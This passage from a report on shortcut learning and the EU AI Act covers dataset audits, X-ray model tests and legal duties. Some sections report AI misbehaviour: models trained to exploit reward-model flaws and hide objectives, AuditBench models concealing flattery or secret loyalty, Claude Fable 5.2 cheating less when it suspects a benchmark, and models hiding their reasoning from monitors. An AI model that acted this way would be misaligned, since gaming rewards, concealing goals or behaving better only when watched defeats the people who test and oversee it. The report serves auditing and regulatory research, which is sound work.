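In the original experiments, the owl preference passed between models only when they shared a base model. A made-up model with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both start at zero. The model's answer to a number task is *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *b*.

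Someone makes a teacher by raising *b* to 2, which makes it answer the number task with 2. A student with the original values then learns to give the same answer. Training raises *a* and *b* equally, because they contribute equally to the answer, and stops when each is 1. The student has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls from data containing only the number 2. If the student's liking for owls depended on a third number instead, the same training would not affect it.

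Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this under simplified conditions. If the teacher and student start from the same point, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

Real data may contain a more specific trace. Schrodi and colleagues, as described by Amjith and colleagues, found that the transfer depends on a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have continued differently. Leaving those places out of training mostly prevented it. A person reading the numbers couldn't find these places, because that requires knowing what other teachers would have written.

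*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between models that don't share a base model, if the requests in the data cover a broad enough range of subjects. Researchers can also produce the effect without having a teacher model write anything, by selecting the existing examples that best fit the teacher's preferences.

Checks for errors, representativeness or bias would find no problems in the lists of numbers. The most useful part of Article 10 is paragraph 2(b), which covers the origin of data. A provider could record which model wrote the training examples, what instructions that model had and whether it shares a base model with the student. The provider could then reduce, but not remove, the risk by using a teacher with a different base model.

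### Scoring text with a model

An inspector can learn more by feeding the text to the model that is about to train on it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed such a method with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and described it in *Persona Vectors*. It has four steps:

1. Write instructions that encourage a trait, such as evil, and others that discourage it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both sets of instructions.
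3. Average the model's internal activity over the answers that show the trait, do the same for those that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the trait's persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity.
4. Feed the model the training answers and measure how far its activity lies along that direction. Subtract the same measurement for the answers the model would have given by itself.

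If the training answers average 3 on the "evil" direction and the model's own answers average 1, the score is 2, and fine-tuning will probably make the model more evil. These scores predicted fairly well how much models changed after fine-tuning. In a collection of real conversations, the method also flagged examples that didn't look problematic to people and that a language model judge had missed. For instance, romantic role-play pushed a model towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

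This is still a dataset audit, but unlike a count of wrong labels, the result applies only to one starting model. The inspector also has to choose which traits to measure in advance. Someone who measured evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts would have no reason to check whether training on bird names makes a model respond as if it were the 19th century.

A direction found in one model may also be misleading in another. Li and colleagues tested this with a related technique on a model that had learned from bad medical advice. Removing that model's own "misalignment direction" lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

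In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They could also make predictions from a prompt's distance from the training prompts. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with the harmfulness of the model's later answers, so closer prompts tended to get worse answers. But distance only predicts which prompts a harmful dataset will affect most. Good medical advice can be just as close to a prompt as bad advice, so an inspector still has to find out whether the dataset is harmful.

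For subliminal learning, Amjith and colleagues mention a method that recovers the teacher's trait by searching for a prompt that would explain the training data. Their own method identifies the trait from the changes in the student's parameters, and it worked for nearly every student. It doesn't need the training data, but it can only be used after training.

### Choosing data to improve a model

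Developers also find it hard to predict the result when they use data to give a model better goals. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. When the models themselves faced fictional dilemmas in a test, their misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

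Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training on the advice to other people had a broader effect. An inspector judging the data by relevance could easily have preferred the dilemmas, because they were closest to the behaviour the developers wanted.

Such successes don't seem typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

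Good data can also appear more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw something similar with financial advice. A small amount of safe advice quickly corrected a misaligned model, which then resisted further bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, a difference few inspectors would think of as a safety problem. When the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the corrected model again, though they tested only one model.

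### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

The question of whose training data Article 10 covers also arises when a company builds a hiring tool on another developer's language model without training it further. The company will probably never see most of the text the model was trained on.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a compliance checklist for this kind of tool, developed with an Italian bank. The checklist contains 488 questions about the Act's requirements, but those on Article 10 deal only with test data. They include which parts of a CV the provider expects to predict job performance, and whether the test data represent the likely applicants.

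The questions are sensible, and a provider can answer them. The legal basis for leaving out training data is less certain, because Article 10 allows this only for systems that don't involve training a model. The hiring company hasn't trained anything, but its tool depends on a trained model.

In *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) take the stricter view. They imagine a university admissions tool that uses a language model to compare applicants in pairs. Its provider has fine-tuned the model on five years of the admissions board's decisions. They read the Act as requiring the provider to examine the model's original training data as well, for biases that could lead to discrimination, and they doubt that the provider could do so.

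They also doubt that fine-tuning on carefully chosen data would solve the problem, because it is hard to tell what a model retains from its earlier training. The agents that kept pursuing blue diamonds after training on red crosses support this concern.

The stricter view fits the wording better, but it imposes a duty the provider may be unable to fulfil. The other view is practical, but it would let a provider avoid the training-data rules by buying a model instead of training one. Either way, the provider of the hiring tool must still show that the finished system complies with the Act.

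### What model developers have to document

The Act calls models that can perform many different tasks "general-purpose AI models". Articles 53 and Annexes XI and XII require their developers to provide different information about training data to different recipients:

| Recipient | Information about the data |
| --- | --- |
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Type and origin, amount, main characteristics, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases |
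| Companies that build on the model | Type, origin and methods of preparation |
| The public | A summary of the training content |

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the obligations in the first two rows, unless the model counts as a systemic risk under the Act. None of the obligations in the table requires developers to hand over the training data.

The authorities receive more information than the provider of the hiring tool, even though the provider has to show compliance. Punzi and colleagues argue that the provider needs more of the detail reserved for authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a standard documentation form, but it largely keeps this difference in access. Developers can also withhold trade secrets.

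Article 25(4) offers another route. It requires written agreements under which suppliers give providers of high-risk systems the information and technical access they need. The AI Office may publish model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet done so. A provider negotiating its own terms could ask which models wrote parts of the training data and which base models those models were built on. It could also ask for enough access to the supplied model's internal activity to score its own fine-tuning data, which it could not do with only a description of the original text.

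## What does testing the trained model find, and what does it miss?

A dataset audit ends before the model is finished. With a trained model, a tester can check directly whether its answers depend on a cue. The main methods differ in how much the tester must already suspect about the cue.

### Tests at other hospitals

An external test needs the least suspicion, because the tester doesn't have to guess which cue might fail.

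Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, measured five chest X-ray models on images from four hospitals. One of the models had learned only from the NIH images. Its AUCs for pneumonia and for fluid around the lungs were:

| Test images | Pneumonia | Fluid around the lungs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.678 | 0.862 |
| Alicante | 0.664 | 0.832 |
| Stanford | 0.525 | 0.822 |
| Boston | 0.521 | 0.813 |

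The pneumonia predictions were hardly better than guessing at Stanford and in Boston, but a provider that tested only in Alicante would have concluded that they transfer well. The NIH scores are probably too high, because the model may have seen some of those test images in training.

A lower score doesn't show what went wrong. In Boston, none of the five models scored above 0.61 for pneumonia, which may be partly because of the labels. At Stanford, a model trained on several collections reached 0.748, so it was at least possible to predict the labels there from the images.

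External tests miss cues that are also present at the new site, like the patient positioning that DeGrave and colleagues found in both American and Spanish images. Testing at several very different hospitals helps, but some cues, such as chest drains, appear wherever doctors treat the disease.

### Changing one thing in the picture

A tester can find out which cue a model uses by changing only one feature of an input and seeing whether the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they pasted the photographer's tag onto an image of a sports car.

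Editing also works when the needed cases are rare. A provider can paste a metal token onto the X-rays of 100 healthy patients instead of searching a huge collection for healthy patients whose X-rays already have one.

Adding a disease to an X-ray is harder than pasting in a token. Cooke and colleagues built a tool for this, RoentMod, from existing image generators. It takes a real X-ray and a short text prompt and adds the requested disease while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. Six diseases each appeared in 89% to 99% of the images where they were requested. The researchers dropped two others that the tool added less reliably.

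The researchers then took X-rays with no finding, added one disease at a time, and checked what four models predicted for the other diseases. All four gave higher predictions for diseases the researchers had not added. For example, adding fluid in the lungs affected the prediction for hernia.

The researchers measured these changes in percentiles. An image that ranks above 20% of images for pneumonia before the edit and above 80% afterwards has risen by 60 points. In the ElixrB model, predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points. The Ark+ model showed the smallest effects, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 points.

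The models had apparently learned that a patient with one condition probably has others. This is often true in a hospital, so a model can learn it from a representative, correctly labelled dataset, even though having another condition is a poor reason to diagnose a hernia.

The weakness of this method is that an edit may change more than the tester intended. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other diseases, and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs. A model that predicted an enlarged heart for those images was right. That doesn't explain the hernia predictions, but Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may also contain changes too subtle for people to see.

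They also trained a new model on real and edited images together, which largely removed the effect. Its AUC for pneumonia on the NIH images was 0.746, compared with 0.678 for the model trained only on real images. At Stanford the difference was much smaller (0.549 against 0.525). The new model had also picked up the opposite cue. Each edited image contained only one added disease, so the model's prediction for a disease tended to be too low when another was present.

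### Making a model encode more or less of an attribute

Pasting doesn't work for an attribute such as age, which affects the whole image. Brown and colleagues, who studied the acne model, instead varied how strongly a model encodes the attribute. Their method, shortcut testing, works as follows:

1. Add a second output to the network, which predicts the patient's age from the same internal representation as the diagnosis.
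2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the network to encode age, and a negative one pushes it to discard age.
3. Train many versions with different factors (the researchers used 25 factors and trained five versions with each).
4. For each version, measure how accurately a simple predictor can read age from the representation and how much the diagnostic error rates change with age.

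If the model uses age as a shortcut, versions that encode age more strongly should be less fair, whereas fairness should not change systematically if the model encodes age without using it that way.

The researchers tried this on a model that detects fluid around the lungs. They also removed some patients from the training data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and disease. A negative correlation in the table means that versions of the model tended to be fairer when age was harder to read from them.

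| Training data | Average age difference between sick and healthy patients | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.116 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |

The method therefore detected the strongest shortcut where the researchers had created one. An ordinary test score would have been misleading, because the average AUC was slightly higher with the biased data (0.901) than with the original data (0.882).

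Measuring only how strongly a model encodes age would also have been misleading. Some versions trained on balanced data encoded age about as well as some trained on biased data. But performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the versions trained on balanced data, compared with 47% in those trained on biased data.

This method requires a lot of training and a record of the attribute for each patient. It shows whether a way of training produces a shortcut, but not how much harm the shortcut does. A company that buys a finished model usually can't use the method because it can't retrain the model.

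### Heatmaps when nobody knows what to look for

The horse classifier's heatmaps revealed a cue that nobody had noticed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can generally expect explanation methods to do this.

The researchers trained models on images in which an added cue gave away one class. In one case, the cue was a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to new images and checked that the model changed its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time. This simple edit established the model's reliance on the cue before they tested whether explanations could reveal it.

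In a study with 200 participants, people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue and others did not. These were the median ratings for models that did rely on one:

| What participants saw besides the predictions | Did not know about possible cues | Knew about possible cues |
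| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a feature the tester chose affects the model's prediction. The explanations made participants more doubtful, but only those who saw concept scores and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty model.

Heatmaps also raised false alarms. When a dog picture contained a tag, the heatmaps often highlighted it even for a model that ignored tags. These heatmaps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap for a model that relied only on the tag. The researchers count any score above 0.75 as high.

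These results are consistent with the discovery of the horse tag, which was common and easy to see, so anyone who looked through enough heatmaps would have come across it. For unknown cues, however, Adebayo and colleagues measured what the methods reveal when the tester only has images without the cue. A blurred background was hard to detect even when they tested for it explicitly. Heatmaps are therefore best at suggesting visible cues, which testers can then confirm by editing the image.

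### Looking inside the network

Newer methods examine the model's internal representation. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 of them in one software package and counts how many flag a problem.

In a test of twelve of these methods on artificial data, three flagged a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven of the twelve to agree removed the false alarms, but only five flagged a weak artificial shortcut, so this rule would have missed it.

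On X-rays from Stanford, between six and eight of thirteen methods flagged the patient's sex, depending on the model. Excluding the three unreliable methods, three to five of ten did. The tester has to name the attribute, and ShortKit-ML treats it as a possible shortcut if the model's representation contains information about it that the diagnosis doesn't explain. Brown and colleagues showed that a model can encode such information without using it as a shortcut, so an alarm from ShortKit-ML is a reason to test the model's behaviour.

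Analysing models' internal representations can also reveal differences that their classification scores do not show. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) found such differences when comparing ways of removing shortcuts. The best models combined rebalanced data with training that separates the shortcut cue from the disease inside the network.

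*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, October 2026) makes a much stronger claim for internal analysis. It examines a network that divides an image into 196 patches and has 144 attention heads, components that control how much information the network takes from each patch. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays (62%), one head focused on the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, instead of the lungs. Painting over that corner increased the head's attention to the lungs by an average of 52% in those 123 images and left it almost unchanged in the others.

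The researchers then disabled this head in a diagnostic model. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the X-rays where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Disabling two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, so the shortcut is present but behavioural tests cannot detect it.

The results are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the diagnoses don't depend on the text. The attention head came from a network trained on ordinary photographs, where attending to high-contrast details such as lettering is useful, and it kept doing so after further training on X-rays. A behavioural test would be to paint over the text and see whether the diagnosis changes, but the researchers measured only the effect on attention. Their evidence that part of the network attends to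 text in the corner is a good reason to run that test.

### Auditing a language model

A language model's hidden goal could be almost anything, so a tester can't find it by pasting a goal into the input and watching for a change. In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could still find such a goal.

They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, by exploiting the graders' flaws. Part of the training text described invented flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its objective was:

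| Teams | What they had | Did they find the objective? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | The model's parameters and training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Only the ability to send the model messages and read its answers | No |

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, looking for features in the model's internal activity and trying to provoke revealing answers. Their success is evidence for giving auditors the data, because they found a few relevant themes in a large body of text without knowing what they were looking for.

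It is less clear how much of the success was due to the data. Only one team failed, and it lacked both the data and the parameters, so the missing data may not explain its failure. The training text also described the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. When a model learns a wrong objective by accident, its training data may contain no such text. CoinRun's levels, for example, contained no instruction to run to the wall.

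*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tests auditing without access to the training data. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to admit to it. Another language model acted as the auditor and could make ten guesses about each model.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a third model to write many different text openings for the audited model to continue. Tools for examining internal activity were less useful overall, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

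The auditor's success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues based the document method on the work of Marks and colleagues, whose model may therefore have been relatively easy to audit.

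### Models that suspect a test

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can often tell whether it is being tested. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

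A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's audit looked for cases where the suspicion affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found evidence of this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

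A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The comparison covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

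By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations, so the tests made the models look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other.

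These findings may be compatible. The sentence in the cheating experiment revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, a strong hint about its purpose. On this reading, the purpose the model infers for the test matters most. A tester then can't correct for the effect by assuming that every model behaves slightly worse in use than in tests.

Testers often learn about a model's suspicions by reading its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than AISI expected.

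### Finding suspects and testing them

Training data, by contrast, stay the same whether or not anyone is inspecting them. A dataset audit can also begin before training and produce a list of suspects, as G-AUDIT does by ranking recorded attributes. To find out which suspects a model uses, someone has to test the model. Four cases have both kinds of evidence:

| Suspected cue | Evidence in the data | Evidence from trained models |
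| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographer's tag | On about a fifth of the horse pictures | One classifier relied on it, but removing it left a neural network's output virtually unchanged |
| Giveaway words | A simple classifier reached 67% accuracy without the premises | RoBERTa usually gave the right answer when a new context contradicted the cue |
| Age, for fluid around the lungs | Sick patients were 3.1 years older on average | Versions that encoded age more strongly were slightly less fair |
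| Age, for acne | Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average | Encoding age more strongly had no clear effect on fairness |

The age difference in the data was larger for acne than for the fluid, but the evidence that the model used age as a shortcut was weaker. Brown and colleagues still recommend looking for such correlations first, because within a single task a stronger correlation produced a stronger shortcut. But a provider that relied on the data alone would probably have worried about acne and ignored the fluid.

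A list of suspect attributes also makes testing practical. An image has too many features for a tester to edit each one, but if an audit narrows forty recorded attributes down to five, the provider can test all five. It can paste in or paint over the visible ones and use shortcut testing for attributes such as age.

Investigators can also work backwards from a trained model's mistakes to the data, as they did with the chest drains. External tests and reviews of mistakes are especially valuable because they can expose a failure whose cause nobody has named or recorded. Of the two approaches, only testing works when the cause lies in data the provider has never seen, such as the text used to train a language model it has bought.

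A test result applies only to the version tested. D'Amour and colleagues trained kidney models on the same records, and the models relied on the time of day in different ways. If a provider retrains its model on unchanged data, the audit's list of suspect features remains valid, but the provider has to test again to find out which of them the new version uses.

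## Which legal duties look at the trained model?

Models trained on the same records can rely on different cues, but a law that regulated only data would treat them alike. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act also has duties about how the finished system behaves. The main ones, published on the European Commission's website, are *Article 9* (risk management and testing), *Article 15* (accuracy and robustness), *Article 14* (human oversight) and *Article 72* (monitoring after sale). These duties could make a provider look for shortcuts that nobody suspects, or they could let the provider stop once it meets targets it chose itself.

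### Risk management and testing

Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable.

How much this duty requires depends on how specifically one describes the risk. A provider could hardly foresee that its model will rely on the inverted colours of one department's scanner, but after years of published cases, it can foresee that a chest X-ray model may rely on something other than the lungs. That should be enough to trigger the duty, and an external test is the natural response. A provider that only warns hospitals about new equipment has a weak claim to have managed the risk, because the article also requires it to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

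Providers must also test the system before it goes on the market to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. They must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit this purpose, but the article lets providers choose the metrics.

Suppose the provider of a model for detecting collapsed lungs requires 95% accuracy. In the made-up hospital with 1,000 X-rays, the rule based on chest drains passes with 97.1%, and the rule based on the lungs fails with 91.3%. If the provider instead requires the model to find 80% of untreated cases, the drain rule fails because it finds none, and the lung rule passes with 85%. Choosing metrics in advance prevents a provider from picking a flattering one after seeing the results, but the provider can still choose the wrong one.

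In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and classified each one. Only 27 directly addressed a risk specific to AI, and 11 of those were in Article 10. All 18 requirements in Article 9 were about process. None of the 27 explicitly addressed distribution shift (a change between the training data and the conditions of use), which is what usually exposes a shortcut. The four people who classified the requirements worked at the same institution and agreed least about which ones were specific to AI. Schnitzer and colleagues also point out that Article 9 may cover many more risks than the Act names, because it leaves providers to identify them.

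### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Because this duty concerns the result, a provider whose pneumonia model fails at a hospital it was intended for can't excuse the failure by saying that nobody suspected it relied on the cue. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in their environment, which arguably include a change of scanner.

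However, the article doesn't prescribe any test or specify what level is appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these robustness provisions. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but a true figure can still mislead, like the pooled AUC of the pneumonia model trained on data from two hospitals.

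*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) suggests practical checks for each requirement. For Article 15, these include stress tests, checks on whether the model's confidence matches its performance, and drift detection, which monitors changes in the incoming data. Drift detection could help when a model relies on a cue nobody suspects, because nobody has to know in advance which change will matter. It might well pick up a new scanner but miss a failure on untreated patients, who were in the data from the start.

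Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The agent that cut down its own forest changed its future data in a similar way, though its actions would count as "biased outputs" only on a broad reading.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret the output and override it.

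A radiologist who reads the same X-ray can catch an individual missed diagnosis, but one missed collapsed lung looks like an ordinary mistake. The link with chest drains became clear only when a radiologist reviewed many of the model's errors together, and Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to do that. Buscemi and colleagues propose seven checks for human oversight, but these all concern procedures and safeguards, such as a manual override, and none tests how well people notice the system's mistakes.

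People also tend to rely too much on a system's output, which researchers call automation bias. The article requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness is of limited help when a model has learned a shortcut, because an overseer who distrusts the system still doesn't know which of its answers are unreliable.

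### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 offers a better chance of finding an unsuspected cue, because a system in use processes data from new hospitals, scanners and patients. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to check that it still complies with the Act. According to Recital 155, this should let providers learn from experience and take corrective action in time. Article 9 also requires them to evaluate any new risks that the data reveal.

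Monitoring depends on finding out the right answers. A hospital may learn a day later that a patient had a collapsed lung, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Even with the right answers, an average can hide the problem, as the drain rule's high accuracy hid the untreated patients it missed. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and it could use them to ask for results by site, equipment and type of patient. But the system may already have harmed people by the time monitoring reveals a shortcut.

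### Could the rules on test data require a harder test?

Article 10 also covers test data, so it affects what a test can reveal. A demanding reading would require tests in which the usual correlation is absent or reversed.

There is a good case that the Act requires providers to test on rare cases, such as sick patients without drains. Test data must be sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose, and must take the setting of use into account. Article 9 requires testing to ensure consistent performance for that purpose, and a test set in which nearly all the sick patients have drains provides little evidence of how the model performs on those without them. Providers must also consider how to fill data gaps that prevent compliance with the Act, and a lack of the data needed for Article 9 testing would be such a gap. A combination of datasets can meet the criteria, so the Act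 allows a separate test set of rare cases.

An ordinary reading of a data-quality duty is sometimes enough to catch a model that learns the wrong objective. For example, a model meant to find untreated collapsed lungs may instead learn to detect the chest drains used to treat them. If the data must match the setting of use, it has to include collapsed lungs without drains, which breaks the correlation.

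The demanding reading is harder to defend when the correlation holds where the model will be used. If a pneumonia model is meant for the two hospitals that supplied its data, a test set with equal rates of pneumonia at both would misrepresent them. An inspector could still ask for a separate score for each hospital, which requires no new data and would have exposed the inflated AUC.

There are other objections to the demanding reading. A test set full of rare cases is unrepresentative in the ordinary sense. The data need to reflect the setting only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and the provider decides what that purpose is. If legislators had wanted to require external tests or reversed correlations, they could have written them into Article 9 or 15. The demanding reading would also create uncertainty, because a provider can't know which correlations a regulator will later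 say it should have broken.

It seems right to read the duty as requiring test data to include enough cases of each kind that is important for the intended purpose, at least where published research has shown that models fail on them. That would cover untreated patients with a collapsed lung, but not cases that would expose a cue nobody has discovered. A duty to break every correlation is implausible because nobody could fulfil it. The draft standard on datasets could settle the matter by explaining how test data must differ from training data.

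### Who checks, and what may they see?

For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, providers assess their own compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation. No outsider has to see the data or the model before the system goes on sale, although the Commission can change this later.

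Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management. Unless more standards are published, these providers will need a notified body.

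Medical devices undergo the assessment required by their own legislation, which normally involves a notified body for high-risk AI. The 2026 amendment added an assessment of the provider's quality management under the AI Act, including periodic audits.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes what notified bodies may do:

1. They get full access to the training, validation and test data, where this is relevant and necessary for their work.
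2. They can require further evidence or tests from the provider. If its tests don't satisfy them, they must carry out adequate tests themselves, as appropriate.
3. They get access to the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, and only if they give reasons.

A notified body can therefore examine the parameters only as a last resort, but it can request behavioural tests earlier. If it suspects a shortcut, it can ask for results from another hospital or for predictions on edited images. A full external test requires suitable data. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, writes that its members will need access to manufacturers' datasets and, if necessary, to independent datasets for additional testing.

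Most methods for looking inside a network require its parameters. In Anthropic's audit experiment, only the teams with both the parameters and the training data found the hidden objective. So for a system built on a language model, access to the parameters, the last resort, may be the only check that works. A notified body would have a good argument for that access, because inspecting the data can't show which rule a particular model follows.

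After a system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities take over. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they get full access to the documentation and all the datasets, where necessary. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention parameters. This could matter a great deal, because the code describes how to train and run a model, while the parameters contain the rule it has learned. The authorities also have general powers over products, such as obtaining and inspecting samples, which should allow behavioural tests.

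The EU's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, if a language-model developer sells its own hiring tool, the AI Office supervises the tool, but if another company builds one on the same model, a national authority does. The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and can also order providers to give it access to their systems and explain them.

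### Does correcting the data mean correcting the model?

Suppose an inspector finds that a dataset has too few untreated patients, and the provider adds some. The dataset now complies, but the model on sale has not changed.

In a footnote to *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) say they think that providers must comply with Article 10 at the dataset level, and that changing the model cannot cure a breach. They leave open whether a provider that repairs its data must also remove the effect of the old data from its model.

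Annex VII largely answers the question for systems that a notified body assesses. If a system fails the training-data requirement, the provider must retrain it before applying for another assessment. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union kept this rule for medical devices and other regulated products.

The rule doesn't cover hiring tools and other systems that providers assess themselves, but two other provisions imply that repairing the dataset is not enough for these systems. Article 10(1) requires a system to be "developed on the basis of" data that meet the criteria, and a model trained before the dataset was repaired doesn't meet that requirement. The European Commission's *Article 20* page says that a provider with reason to think a system doesn't comply must immediately bring "that system" into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. This reading seems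 stronger than one that would let a provider keep selling a model built on defective data, but the Act doesn't state it outright.

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. A provider might hope to use it to avoid the cost of retraining, though it's unclear whether unlearning itself counts as retraining. It could help with wrongly labelled X-rays, but it can't add data on untreated patients who were missing from the training data.

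Retraining on better data may not remove the shortcut. Kina and Petersen's network relied heavily on chest drains even though its training data included untreated patients. A provider that retrains therefore has to test the new model, and Article 43 requires a new assessment if the change is substantial.

Conversely, a model can learn a shortcut even when the data meet every criterion. The retraining rule in Annex VII doesn't apply then, because nothing is wrong with the training data. If the shortcut makes the system inaccurate or unsafe, it may breach Article 9 or 15, and Article 20 still requires the provider to fix or withdraw it. The provider could fix the system without changing which patients are included, for example by outlining the collapsed area on each image or using a different loss function.

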